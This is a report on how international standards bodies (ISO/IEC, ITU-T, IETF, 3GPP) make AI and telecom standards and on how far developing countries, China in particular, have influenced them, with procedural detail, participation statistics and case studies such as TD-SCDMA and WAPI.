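# Can developing countries influence international AI safety standards?

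## How international standards are made, and what counts as influence

A technical standard is a published specification of how to make, test or manage something. Examples include the dimensions of A4 paper, the barcode on a milk carton and the procedure a laboratory uses to show that its measurements are reliable. Most standards are voluntary, but firms follow them because customers, suppliers or regulators expect it and because products built to the same specification work together. The stakes for poorer countries are large. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025), nontariff measures (trade rules other than customs duties) now shape nearly 90 percent of world trade, and most of them have some link to standards.

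Committees have been writing international standards for artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. AI safety standards cover how to assess, test or manage the risks of AI systems. In principle, any country can join the main committees, but rich countries and large firms supply most of the drafters. Whether developing countries can change the content of a standard depends a good deal on procedure, which varies between standards bodies.

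### Who writes them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1947, is a federation of national standards bodies with one member per country, such as the Bureau of Indian Standards and the Kenya Bureau of Standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a similar structure and covers electrical and electronic technology. The two run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, which set up a subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, in 2017. *Small yards, big tents* (Kerry, 2024), a Brookings Institution paper, lists ISO, IEC, the International Telecommunication Union and the IEEE among the leading bodies for AI standards.

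The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies and universities also take part. Its standards arm is ITU-T. The IEEE, an engineers' association with American roots, gives votes to individual professionals or companies, not countries. Countries also have no vote in 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks. It is a partnership of seven regional telecom standards organisations, one of them Chinese and one Indian, and a company takes part by joining one of the seven.

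The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core protocols, is the most open of them on paper. Anyone can join, most of the work happens by email, and participants decide by "rough consensus", a broad agreement that some may still dislike. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, a chapter of the same 2025 report, shows that open membership does not guarantee broad participation. Regular participants give about nine hours a week, the IETF estimates that people need 15 to 20 years to feel that they understand its processes well, and 80 percent of participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America. ISO is slower because its experts and then its member countries must agree, but each member country has an equal vote, regardless of how many AI engineers it has.

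### From proposal to vote

ISO and IEC follow the same rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. ISO/IEC (2026) rewrote it this year, and the new edition took effect on 5 October 2026 under a circular from ISO (2026).

For each committee, a country can choose to be a participating or an observing member. Participating members must vote and contribute to meetings. Observing members receive the documents and may comment on them and attend meetings. The organisations demote a participating member to observer if it does not answer a reminder after failing to vote, or after missing two meetings in a row with no expert at work. Abstaining counts as voting, so a standards body can remain a participating member even if nobody there understands the draft.

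| Stage | Who acts | What the text needs to move on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Participating members vote, over 12 weeks or a shortened 8 | Two-thirds of those voting in favour, and experts from at least five participating members (four in a committee of 16 or fewer) |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus in the group |
| Committee draft | Participating and observing members comment, over 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it |
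| Enquiry draft | All national standards bodies may vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative |
| Final draft | All national standards bodies may vote, over 6 weeks | The same thresholds, with no further technical changes |

A project must reach the final-draft stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. A chair may skip the committee draft if the experts already agree, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication.

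The working group develops most of a standard's content. Only participating members and some outside organisations with a formal liaison can appoint experts to it, so an observing country can comment on the text but cannot help write it. The experts serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates. Their influence depends on attending meetings, reading the draft, and proposing wording that the others can accept. The group works in English by default.

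The country that proposes a project has an advantage because ISO and IEC expect it to supply a first draft, or at least an outline, and to nominate the project leader. Any national standards body may propose a project, but finding five participating members willing to assign experts to it is harder, and a small country needs allies before the vote to do so.

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached by a process that tries to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, whether an objector is an "important part" of those interests. If it decides the objector is not, it records the objection and carries on. If it decides the objector is, it must try in good faith to resolve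 the objection. The objector can appeal but has no veto.

That gives influence to whoever holds the chair and the secretariat. A national standards body runs the secretariat at its own expense and nominates the chair, whom the parent committee then confirms. The chair and the secretariat must both set aside their national positions. ISO and IEC now encourage secretariats to look for chairs in other countries, which may in time spread the posts more widely. The World Bank found that ISO standards come out three to four months sooner, on average, when the secretariat is in a high-income country. Better staffing could explain this correlation, but the finding suggests that the secretariat is worth holding.

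When the text goes to a vote, the thresholds give countries outside the committee more power than one might expect. Suppose all 30 participating members of a committee vote yes or no, as do 30 countries with no seat on it. To pass, the draft needs at least 20 votes in favour from participating members and no more than 15 negative votes out of the 60. Eleven participating members can therefore block the draft. Sixteen outside countries can also block it, even if every participating member votes in favour.

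In practice this power is limited. ISO and IEC do not count abstentions or negative votes that come without technical comments, so each of the 16 outsiders would need someone able to write a technical objection. A country that wants a change may not vote yes on condition that the committee makes it, and has to vote no and give its reasons. The committee must respond to every comment at the enquiry stage but may reject any of them, and by the final vote it is too late to change the substance.

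### Texts that arrive finished

Some standards are first written outside ISO and IEC. A consortium of firms or one country's standards body may already have a finished specification and want it recognized as an international standard. JTC 1 long ran a fast track for such texts. Microsoft's disputed document format went through it in 2007 and 2008. Countries voted over five months, met to settle the comments, and could then change their votes.

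In October 2026 a single "adoption process" replaced both the fast track and the parallel route by which JTC 1 took in specifications from approved consortia. A participating member, the committee's secretariat or a liaison organisation can propose a document from any source. A consortium can also become a "recognized submitter", initially for two years, if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it. Once a document is proposed, the members have four weeks to vote on whether to begin the process, which also requires a two-thirds majority. If they agree, the document skips the working group and goes to all countries as an enquiry draft, under the ordinary thresholds.

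The important difference is that ISO and IEC publish the text as it stands if the draft passes that vote and no comment calls for an immediate change. If a change is necessary, the adoption ends, and the document drops out unless the submitter agreed in advance to move it into the normal process. A country that first sees the text at the enquiry vote can help to reject it but cannot edit it. However, a developing country with a good national standard and a participating member's seat could use this route too.

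### Why a voluntary text binds

A voluntary standard becomes compulsory when a law refers to it, and international trade law pushes governments to use international standards in their laws. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), in force since 1995, requires every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to use relevant international standards, where they exist, as a basis for its technical regulations, which are compulsory rules for products. The same duty covers procedures for checking that products comply. A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because of climate, geography or basic technological problems, but it may have to defend the choice in a trade dispute. If it follows the standard, its rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

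So a country that did not take part in the committee can still end up basing its own law on the committee's text. The agreement does not name the bodies whose standards qualify, but a WTO committee has set six principles for them, including openness, consensus and a "development dimension". ISO and IEC designed their Directives to meet all six.

The duty has limits. It does not require any country to regulate, and members accept that developing countries need not base their regulations on standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. The agreement also covers only goods. A hospital that imports a scanner with AI inside is buying a product, but a person who uses a chatbot on a foreign server is probably buying a service, and the WTO's agreement on services gives international standards much less force.

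Domestic law can give standards added force. In the European Union, a firm that follows a "harmonised standard", one written at the European Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the rule behind it. Kerry notes that European bodies often adopt ISO and IEC texts for this purpose, sometimes with modifications. An exporter in Vietnam or Brazil may then have to meet an ISO clause to sell in Europe.

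A ministry can make a standard compulsory for every bidder by writing it into a tender, without any legislation, and private buyers do the same by contract. Governments have more freedom in purchasing because the TBT Agreement leaves their purchasing specifications to a separate procurement agreement that most developing countries have not joined. A state that buys a great deal can therefore bring a standard into use at home, or favour one of its own.

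### AI safety standards at the end of 2026

AI already has some international standards, though the World Bank sees "huge gaps" there and in biotechnology, in contrast to the abundance of standards for things like packaged potato chips. By Kerry's count, SC 42 had issued 17 standards and reports by March 2024 and had 27 more in progress. It has published more since. They cover vocabulary, risk management, governance, data quality and methods for testing particular properties.

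The best-known international AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation, not a model. A company that adopts it must set a policy for its AI work, assess the risks and the effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify that the company's procedures meet the standard, but the certificate does not show that any particular model is safe.

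Certification also needs auditors, and some countries have far fewer than others. The World Bank counts fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards in Ethiopia and 12,000 in Germany. A firm in Addis Ababa may have to buy its certificate abroad, however good its practices are.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, also from 2023, is a testing standard that sets out how to use formal methods (mathematical proof) to assess whether a neural network is robust. For example, a proof can show that an image classifier gives the same label to every picture that differs from a given one by less than a fixed amount, whereas testing thousands of such pictures could miss a counterexample. Formal methods are of little help with chatbots, whose failures seldom come from small numerical changes in the input. Developers test chatbots mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring method, and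 ISO texts have only begun to include them.

### Who counts as a developing country

In the cases below, a developing country is one that the World Bank classes as low-income or middle-income by national income per head. Other definitions are in use; at the WTO, for example, a country declares itself to be developing.

The choice of definition matters most for China and India. In the World Bank's July 2025 classification, India was a lower-middle-income country and China was an upper-middle-income country, close to the high-income line. China has some of the world's largest telecom and AI firms, a state strategy for international standards, and enough engineers to staff committees. India has fewer such firms but has a home market that suppliers do not want to lose. Malawi and Bolivia have neither such firms nor such a market. If China counts as a developing country, then developing countries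 as a group clearly do shape international standards, which nearly settles the question.

In 2024, standards bodies in upper-middle-income countries took part in an average of 125 ISO and IEC committees each, but the median was 48. The gap suggests that a few very active members, probably including China, raise the average. The cases therefore discuss China and India by name, and a success for either is weak evidence about other developing countries.

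### Four tests of influence

Neither ISO nor the World Bank has an agreed measure of influence over a standard. This report uses its own four tests: presence, text, agenda and uptake.

A country passes the test of *presence* if it holds a seat, sends people and votes. Presence is the easiest thing to count and the weakest evidence of influence. In a survey of 116 national standards bodies that the World Bank and ISO ran in 2025, 69 percent of those in low-income countries named cooperation with other countries as a main benefit of taking part, and 62 percent named influence over the content. Many delegations come partly to learn and to meet people. Nearly half of the delegates from low-income countries are staff of the standards body itself, while those from high-income countries mostly come from industry, where the people who build the systems work.

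Under the *text* test, a country has influence if something it proposed appears in the published standard. This test is stricter and harder to check, because working drafts are rarely public. Experts also serve in a personal capacity, so a clause written by an Indian engineer at an American company doesn't belong to any particular country. The best evidence is a written proposal, called a "contribution", that can be compared with the final wording. Negative votes that force a change in the wording also count.

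*Agenda* is about what gets standardised or tested at all. A country has this kind of influence if its efforts lead a committee to take up or drop a subject, or lead testers to look for a failure they had ignored. Defeating a draft counts. So would getting AI systems tested in Swahili where developers had tested only in English, even if the country wrote none of the test items.

A country passes the test of *uptake* if others use what it wrote, for example if manufacturers build to it, regulators cite it or laboratories test with it. Many published standards go unused, so a country can get its clause into a standard without changing what anyone does. A specification or test method can also spread without a vote at an international standards body, because it is useful or because a big buyer requires it.

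A country can therefore pass any one of these tests without passing the others. None of them shows what would have happened without that country's involvement. If five delegations wanted the same clause, the one whose wording was adopted may have made little difference. This limitation applies to the cases in this report.

The cases test three rival answers. The World Bank thinks countries can gain influence in stages, by adapting international standards to local conditions, then aligning with them, and writing new ones wherever they have the expertise. It also finds that developing countries sit on fewer than a third of ISO's technical committees, and a more pessimistic reading of that finding is that a lack of money, skills and large firms will keep most of them out. Others think standards bodies are the wrong target, because the most advanced AI changes too fast for them and the real influence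 lies with whoever builds and runs the tests.

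## The ITU programme to bring developing countries into standard-setting

If a lack of money and trained people keeps most developing countries out of standard-setting, then paying for their delegates' travel, teaching them the procedure and hiring interpreters should lead them to write more standards. The standards body ITU-T has been trying this for more than twenty years. Its member states adopted Resolution 44, on "bridging the standardization gap", at Florianópolis, Brazil, in 2004. They have revised it at all five of their assemblies since, most recently in New Delhi in October 2024.

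ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations, and about a dozen study groups draft them, each with its own subject. ITU counts economies in transition as developing countries, so its studies of the standardization gap cover the Czech Republic as well as Mali and Zambia.

### What the programme offers

Fellowships help delegates from poorer countries attend meetings. Between January 2022 and June 2024, the ITU received 763 requests from eligible delegates and awarded 318 fellowships, about 42 percent of the requests, according to the report that the head of its standards secretariat gave to the New Delhi assembly (ITU, 2024). Spread evenly over the eleven study groups of the time, that is about 29 awards per group in two and a half years.

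The fellowships also cover only part of the cost. According to ITU's *Bridging the Standardization Gap*, the programme's current web page, a fellowship covers either travel or daily living costs, so the delegate's ministry or regulator has to pay the rest. The country must have paid its ITU dues. Applicants have to show, among other things, long-term commitment, language skills and the contributions they have already submitted. These criteria make sense for a programme that wants the same people to return, but they favour delegates who are already taking part.

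Regional groups are probably the part of the programme closest to drafting standards. Countries in a region agree on a proposal and submit it to the parent study group as a written contribution, so it already has several countries' support. ITU had 26 such groups in 2024, eight of them for Africa. Coverage varies by subject. Study Group 3, which handles economic and policy questions, has a group in each of the six regions, while Study Group 15, which handles network infrastructure, has none.

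In ITU's *Resolution 44* (2024), member states call for interpretation at every plenary of a study group or working party whenever participants request it. In practice, ITU normally provides interpreters only for closing plenaries, and only when its budget allows. Software now translates formal meeting documents into all six official languages. ITU also translates every standard approved through its traditional procedure, but it translated only ten standards from the faster alternative procedure in 2022–2024, on request.

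Remote access has grown the most. In 2008 ITU-T held a little over 100 remote meetings, with about 700 participants. In 2023 ITU recorded 4,143 online meetings and 68,734 connections to them. The programme also ran more than 50 training events between 2022 and 2024. Its current formats include online "contribution clinics", which teach participants how to prepare and submit a proposal a week or two before the deadline for a meeting. Japan's communications ministry helps pay for the programme.

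Companies and universities that want their own seats beside their governments pay membership fees. A company can join as a Sector Member or as an Associate, which takes part in a single study group, and universities join as Academia. Since January 2020, small and medium-sized firms have been able to become Associates at a reduced fee, and 76 of the 234 Associates had done so by 2024. The New Delhi assembly also invited the ITU Council, which governs the union between its main conferences, to consider waiving fees for new academic members from developing countries for up to one four-year study period.

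Total membership rose from 429 in 2012 to 674 in 2024. Universities and Associates account for nearly all of the increase, while the number of Sector Members rose from 262 to 268.

### What ITU found when it studied the gap

ITU has looked into the problem several times. Laura DeNardis, then at Yale Law School, wrote the first big study, *Measuring and Reducing the Standards Gap* (2010), with Korean funding. It compared eight countries' answers to a questionnaire about their own capacity. China reported thousands of people in standards work and the Czech Republic about 1,300. Zambia's regulator had about eight professionals in ITU study groups. Mali reported no private firms in standards development and no government funding for it.

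She gave five reasons why developing countries take little part in international bodies. Membership, travel and staff cost money. The countries have too few experts. The work happens in English and in a professional culture that may be unfamiliar. Private firms carry much of the cost in rich countries but do not do so in poorer ones. Finally, there are so many standards bodies that no developing country could realistically take part in all of them.

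The absence of firms is probably the most important obstacle, since it contributes to several of the others. More than 85 percent of national standards bodies in the developing world were government bodies, and two-thirds of the industry organisations at ITU-T's 2008 assembly came from developed countries. Leadership posts were easier to share out, and after an effort by ITU, developing and least developed countries together held just over half of the study group chairs. Holding a post does not guarantee much activity, however, and an appendix to ITU's report to the 2024 assembly lists the vice-chairs who missed meetings.

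A larger follow-up used the same questionnaire, slightly modified. ITU sent it to 162 countries in 2009 and again in late 2010 to those that had not answered. Only 35 replied, and 33 gave enough information to classify. Mauree (2012), in *ICT Standardization Capabilities of Developing Countries*, sorted them into four levels:

| Level | What a country at this level does | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
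| 1 | Mainly buys products built to standards | 16 |
| 2 | Also makes products or services that follow standards | 10 |
| 3 | Also takes an active part in regional or international bodies | 6 |
| 4 | Also has a national strategy and influences the direction of new standards | 1 (China) |

The true picture was probably worse, because countries with weak institutions seem less likely to return a long questionnaire. Burkina Faso had only two experts active in ITU-T's study groups. Egypt, a level higher, had about a hundred people developing standards at home, a vice-chair in one study group and the chair of that group's Arab regional group. Mauree found that developing countries took part in administrative matters, such as country codes and the rates operators pay each other to complete calls, but were less active in technical work. The regional groups show a similar pattern today.

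The latest of the three studies is the weakest as evidence. ITU issued a new questionnaire in 2018, extended the deadline by nine months because so few countries had answered, and ended with 26 responses, from 24 countries by its own count. ITU (2020) attributed weak participation to the high cost of attending meetings, frequent changes of delegate, delegations too small to specialise and a shortage of standards activity. The survey did not test these causes, because the questionnaire asked which standards countries used and why. They come from the report's own overview and are the judgement of people who know the organisation well. They are still plausible. For example, a standard can take years to write, and a new delegate has to learn the argument and get to know the people involved.

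At New Delhi, after twenty years of effort, the member states recorded that developing countries' participation had progressively increased but was "often limited to the final approval and implementation stages", with less of a part in preparing proposals in the working groups. The programme therefore seems to have increased these countries' presence much more than their influence over the text. It is hard to be more exact, because the programme's chapter in the 2024 report covers fellowships, training events and regional groups but has no figure for contributions from developing countries or for how many of them reached a published standard. DeNardis's study included contributions by country of origin among the indicators for tracking the gap.

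### What a country can stop

A country that arrives only for the approval stage can achieve more at ITU-T than at ISO, because governments have more power there to block a text. ITU-T approves standards in two ways. Texts with regulatory or policy consequences go through the traditional procedure. A study group "determines" that a draft is ready, the secretariat sends it to member states for consultation, and the group takes it up again at its next meeting, where a single member state's opposition can stop it. Most technical texts go through a faster procedure based on online comments. If a dispute over one of these texts reaches a meeting, two opposing states are needed to block it. In the earlier ISO example, blocking a text took sixteen outside countries, each with a technical objection.

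A small ministry with one delegate and no drafters therefore gets the most from that delegate by having them in the room at the end, which may partly explain why participation is concentrated there. The delegate can also offer consent in return for a change of wording, and member states may propose alternative text during the consultation. But this power mostly helps a country keep out clauses it dislikes, and does little to help it get a subject covered at all.

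In January 2026, the European Union and thirty rich and middle-income countries brought a proposal to a Geneva meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group, which looks after ITU-T's working methods. The proposal included a checklist for assessing how standards affect human rights. Some delegations objected that such assessments belonged to governments or other UN bodies, and a long discussion ended without agreement. Under ITU's *(Draft) Report of the meeting of WP1/TSAG* (2026), the sponsors can come back with more detail or raise the matter at a higher level.

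Participants at the same meeting disagreed about what support a new project needs. Three Chinese organisations proposed that any two members should be enough. China, Russia, Brazil, Nigeria, Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Huawei agreed. The United States, Canada, Sweden, Australia and Japan, along with Apple, Ericsson, Nokia and Broadcom, wanted the two to come from different countries, according to ITU's *Draft Report of RG-WM Meeting "Working Methods"* (2026). The draft sent out for consultation kept the lower requirement, with a note about the disagreement.

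This was a provisional success for developing countries on a rule that shapes the agenda. A Nigerian regulator and a Nigerian operator could start a project together without a foreign ally. Two Chinese companies could also do this, and they have far more engineers to carry on the work.

### South Africa's proposal

Only delegates who are physically present can take part in formal decisions, so a country needs someone in the room to block a text. Remote delegates can speak in most study group sessions, but for the opening and closing plenaries, the leaders of each study group decide whether remote delegates may take part or only watch a webcast.

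The working sessions that delegates can join from home usually have no interpreters. The closing plenary, where most decisions are made, normally has them, but remote delegates may be unable to speak there.

South Africa brought two papers on this to the January meeting. According to ITU's *Summary of contributions of the second TSAG meeting* (2026), it argued that tight budgets and scarce fellowships keep developing countries from attending in person, which is the only way they can take part in decisions. It offered three options, and Sudan supported it. The first was evidently to extend online participation to decisions, since the second was an alternative under which only developing countries could speak online in plenary sessions, especially closing ones, without joining in formal decisions. The third was to add practical advice to ITU-T's guidelines on remote participation.

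Most members were sympathetic to the options, but little came of them. They did not agree to the first, partly because the ITU Council and the Plenipotentiary Conference, the union's supreme body, set the policy on remote participation, and an advisory group cannot overrule them. Members replied that most of the second option already happened and that any such right should go to everyone. They thought existing training already provided most of what the third option proposed. The meeting invited further papers with specific wording and added one sentence to the guidelines, which also had to deal with a Chinese paper on remote participation.

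The guidelines are not binding. Australia, Canada, Sudan and the United Kingdom proposed turning them into a Recommendation, which would carry more weight, but the group put that off until after the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference. When the working party forwarded the revised guidelines for agreement on 30 January, someone remarked in the closing discussion that it was important to get developing countries to physical meetings. Helping them attend in person is the older remedy, and it depends on the fellowship budget.

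Strictly, South Africa passed the text test, since its papers led to a new sentence in an ITU document, but the rule it wanted to change stayed the same. As typically happens to a country that brings a problem without a drafted clause, it was asked for wording, which someone then had to draft after the meeting.

### Whether the work had already left

The case for this programme depends on ITU-T being worth influencing. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant with long experience in cybersecurity standards, argued in 2013 that it was not. In CircleID's *Minding the Gap at the ITU-T*, he called the body a shell whose work had moved to dozens of other venues, such as 3GPP for mobile networks, the IETF and similar groups for the internet and the web, and developer forums for the big platforms. He wrote that smartphones, tablets and laptops owed essentially nothing to ITU-T.

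He thought the programme also did harm. In his view, ITU was telling developing countries that growth depended on national standards built from ITU-T Recommendations and backed by regulation and compulsory testing, a model most rich countries had dropped decades before. He wanted ITU to stop spending poor countries' scarce resources on its own meetings and leadership posts, and instead to teach them where standards really came from and help pay for them to take part there.

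Part of this was exaggerated. The World Bank credits ITU-T with standards for transport and access networks, cybersecurity, digital financial services and public key infrastructure, the system of digital certificates behind secure web connections. ITU-T approved more than 900 new and revised texts between 2022 and 2024, and Google and Meta joined as Sector Members in the same period. On the main point, though, ITU's own evidence supports Rutkowski. Its 2020 study found that more and more developing countries were using other bodies' standards even where ITU-T had its own, and called this growth "concerning". This is probably because they buy their technology from developed countries, and the standards come with the equipment.

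ITU's answer concerns who can take part. In its 2020 study, it stresses that 193 states belong to ITU-T, that any of them can submit a proposal, and that attending the drafting meetings and reading the finished standards are both free. A country can take part without a telecom industry, whereas in 3GPP it would need a company or institute able to join. Rutkowski's plan would put developing countries' engineers closer to the real drafting, but the engineers would lack the power to object that their governments have in Geneva.

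A forum where one government can hold up a text is less attractive to firms that want a specification quickly, and they can take the work elsewhere. The more a veto helps countries that cannot draft standards themselves, the more reason it probably gives industry to leave.

The same trade-off applies to AI. ITU-T has had expert groups on AI in health, farming, disaster management and driving, and in 2024 it began a joint effort with ISO and IEC on watermarking and deepfake detection. Most of this work concerns particular sectors or kinds of content. Governments could use their position in ITU-T to put safety testing on its agenda, but they could not make the leading developers write the tests there.

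### A body without a membership fee

The IETF offers a rough test of how much fees matter, since it charges no membership fee and runs on about $7 million a year. If fees were the main barrier, its 7,831 participants in 2024 should have come from all over the world, and not four-fifths of them from Europe and North America. Figures that the IETF took from its 2025 community survey are similar:

| Region | Share of participants, 2025 |
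| --- | --- |
| Europe | 40.6% |
| North America | 35.9% |
| Asia | 11.2% |
| Africa | 3.2% |
| Latin America | 3.1% |
| Oceania | 2.7% |
| Middle East | 1.3% |

More than half of the participants worked in business and another 22 percent in academia, where employers can give them time to take part. Regular participants give nine hours a week, more than a fifth of a full-time job. A network equipment maker can treat that as a business expense. A regulator with eight standards specialists would find it hard to spare even one, and a country like Mali in 2010 had no firm that could be asked to send someone.

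The IETF also works in English, its culture grew up around American and European engineers, and travelling to its meetings costs money. So its figures can't show that fees make no difference at ITU-T, where a lower fee did bring in small firms. They also don't show that fellowships are pointless, and ITU turned down or left unanswered 445 requests for them in two and a half years. But a fellowship pays part of the cost of attending a meeting, while most drafting happens between meetings, and an engineer needs an employer who will pay for that time.

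## China's rise in telecom standards

China shows what can happen when a developing country's employers do pay for that time. In ITU-T's 2001–2004 study period, Chinese delegates held one vice-chair and three posts as rapporteur, the expert who leads the work on a single topic. By 2017–2020 they held the largest share of posts of any country. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, compared the two periods:

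| Posts in ITU-T | China, 2001–2004 | China, 2017–2020 | US, 2001–2004 | US, 2017–2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chairs and vice-chairs of study groups and working parties | 1 | 25 | 22 | 5 |
| Rapporteurs | 3 | 89 | 60 | 16 |

SESEC took its figures from Chinese media, but *China's Evolution in International Standardization* (Gong and Zhang, 2025), a background paper for the World Bank, gives the same figures for China. *A New "Great Game?"* (Exovera, 2022), a study that the US Congress ordered, also found a Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur on 56 of the 81 topics ITU-T was working on.

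China's share of the top posts changed less. Chinese delegates chaired two of the eleven study groups in 2017–2020, the same number as Japanese delegates, but Chinese delegates chaired only one in 2022–2024. Vice-chair posts are easy to get because each group has five or more. China leads in working-level posts, for which few others compete.

Written contributions grew too. In *China's Participation in ITU-T Standardization Activities and Experience Sharing on BSG*, a talk at an ITU forum for Asia, Li counted 12,774 contributions from Chinese members between 1998 and 2017. The annual number passed 1,000 in 2011 and then settled at 1,100 to 1,200. In *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation*, Klotz (2023) collected almost 50,000 contributions from ITU's website and found that China's share of the annual total rose from about 4 percent in 2002 to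 31 percent in 2010 and 55 percent in 2021.

Part of that increase probably came from other members leaving. American posts fell by about three-quarters between the two periods, and Li mentioned in the talk that some leading firms had cut back their work in the study groups. This fits Rutkowski's complaint that the important work had moved elsewhere. But China also rose in 3GPP, one of the places that work had moved to. Chinese organisations' share of the chair and vice-chair posts there grew from 17 percent in 2012 to 36 percent in 2021, according to *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021), a report from the non-profit DiploFoundation.

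China held 21 leadership posts in ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, the third-largest share, counting both committee secretariats and working group convenorships. In IEC, it held six secretariats in 2012 and 15 in 2024, still far behind Germany's 38. These figures come from *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), a report by Australia's United States Studies Centre.

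### A mobile standard that stayed at home

China's first big attempt to write a global telecom standard succeeded on paper. In 1997 the ITU invited proposals for the third generation of mobile networks (3G). China submitted TD-SCDMA in June 1998, in a proposal signed by the responsible minister and two vice-ministers. Datang, a company newly separated from a state research academy, developed it with Siemens of Germany, which had put about $1 billion into the project by early 2001. TD-SCDMA sent and received on a single frequency, while its two main rivals, W-CDMA from Europe and CDMA2000 from the United States, used separate radio channels.

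ITU accepted TD-SCDMA in November 1999 as one of five radio standards and confirmed it in May 2000 as one of three global 3G standards. 3GPP accepted it in March 2001 (Kshetri, Palvia and Dai, 2011, *Chinese institutions and standardization*). By the text test, this was about as complete a result as a country can get, since the published standard included a whole Chinese specification.

Almost nobody outside China used TD-SCDMA, the Chinese 3G standard. W-CDMA ran on 162 networks in 72 countries by June 2007, and CDMA2000 had 166 operators in 73 countries by September 2006. In June 2008, TD-SCDMA had one operator, China Mobile, which had launched a trial service in eight cities that April. Buyers could choose from about 100 TD-SCDMA handset models, compared with more than 650 for W-CDMA.

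The Chinese government did a great deal to help TD-SCDMA. In 2002 it set aside 155 MHz of radio spectrum for the standard and 60 MHz for each rival, and in 2006 it made TD-SCDMA the national 3G standard. It postponed the 3G licences several times, and when it issued them in January 2009, it assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile and the two foreign standards to the other operators. Kshetri and colleagues thought TD-SCDMA might well be less efficient than more proven standards, but that state ownership and national pride made this matter less in China than it would have elsewhere. Zhang, in *Meso-level factors in technological transitions*, called TD-SCDMA "a political success but an economic failure".

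ITU's acceptance of China's standard counted for little because ITU did not have to choose one standard. It approved several incompatible standards side by side, so accepting China's did not hurt the European and American firms, and approval did not oblige any operator to buy equipment. W-CDMA and CDMA2000 equipment was available to operators abroad years before equipment for China's standard, and more phones worked with those two systems.

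### A security standard that lost the vote

WAPI was a Chinese method for encrypting and authenticating connections to a wireless network. It competed with 802.11i, which the IEEE approved in 2004 for the same purpose. China first tried to use its home market, planning to require WAPI in wireless equipment sold there. Foreign firms would have had to partner with one of 11 Chinese companies, according to Ellinger's (2006) slides for a Stanford course. The US State Department objected, and China postponed the policy.

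China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC. Their members argued about it at meetings in Orlando, Geneva and Beijing between November 2004 and August 2005, then put WAPI and 802.11i through the fast track at the same time. Voting on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006. A text needed approval from at least 75 percent of the national bodies that voted, according to ISO/IEC (2006), the amendment that contained 802.11i.

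| | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAPI | 8 | 17 | 32% |
| 802.11i | 24 | 3 | 89% |

IT World Canada took these counts from ISO's statement, and the website of China's education and research network, CERNET, gave the same numbers of votes in favour. WAPI would have needed 19 of the 25 votes.

Secrecy was one reason WAPI lost. According to the IEEE's working group, which wanted the other standard to win, WAPI used an algorithm that its developers had not disclosed, and its supporters would not supply working devices to companies outside China. The complaint was reasonable, because a national standards body can hardly endorse a security method that its experts cannot examine.

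The Chinese group behind WAPI accused the IEEE of misleading ISO members and asked ISO to investigate, saying it had 49 pieces of evidence. InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reports that the group also named Intel in the dispute. Despite the appeal, a meeting in June 2006 confirmed WAPI's defeat, and by Ellinger's timeline ISO published 802.11i in July.

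China had one of the world's largest markets for wireless equipment but only one vote, and it could not use the size of its market to gain more votes. Threatening to close that market had already damaged its goodwill with the country whose firms made most of the chips. South Korea had a much smaller market but did better at home with its own standard. *The political economy of standards setting by newcomers* compared WAPI with WIPI, a Korean platform for mobile internet services. Both were government projects, but Korea ratified WIPI while China postponed WAPI indefinitely.

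### How the later rise worked

Exovera says China changed its approach because of these failures and that of a Chinese alternative to the DVD. By 2013, the government was telling agencies, in a plan for connected devices, to submit proposals to international standards bodies and "fight for" leadership positions in them. Chinese organisations had earlier brought finished technology to the committees from outside, but now they worked mostly within them.

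Government money helped China gain influence in telecom standards. Central and regional authorities reportedly pay companies that lead work in the main standards bodies up to one million yuan (about $155,000) a year, according to *Geopolitics of digital standards*. Local governments offer smaller sums. In March 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang district offered up to 30,000 yuan to any organisation that took part in writing an international standard. The national standards administration uses reporting forms to count the chairs Chinese experts hold, the standards they lead, the votes they cast and the meetings they attend. For 2021 the industry ministry wanted Chinese organisations to lead more than 100 international projects.

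China would not have gained much influence over telecom standards without firms that had technology to standardise. Five companies (Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom) supplied almost a quarter of all the contributions Klotz collected for 2000–2022. They sell or run the equipment that the standards describe, so a clause that matches their products saves them money. Firms can also charge for "standard-essential" patents, which anyone building to the standard must use. According to Gong and Zhang, Chinese firms held 40.8 percent of the 5G patent families declared to ETSI, the European telecom standards body, by December 2024. Companies make these declarations themselves, so Chinese firms' true share of essential patents may be different.

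3GPP provides the best evidence that this activity affected the text of the standards, because its statistics separate what companies submitted from what the groups approved. Huawei led on both counts for 5G in 2021, ahead of Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm. As of March 2024, Chinese firms accounted for 34 percent of the adopted proposals from the ten largest contributors, according to Gong and Zhang.

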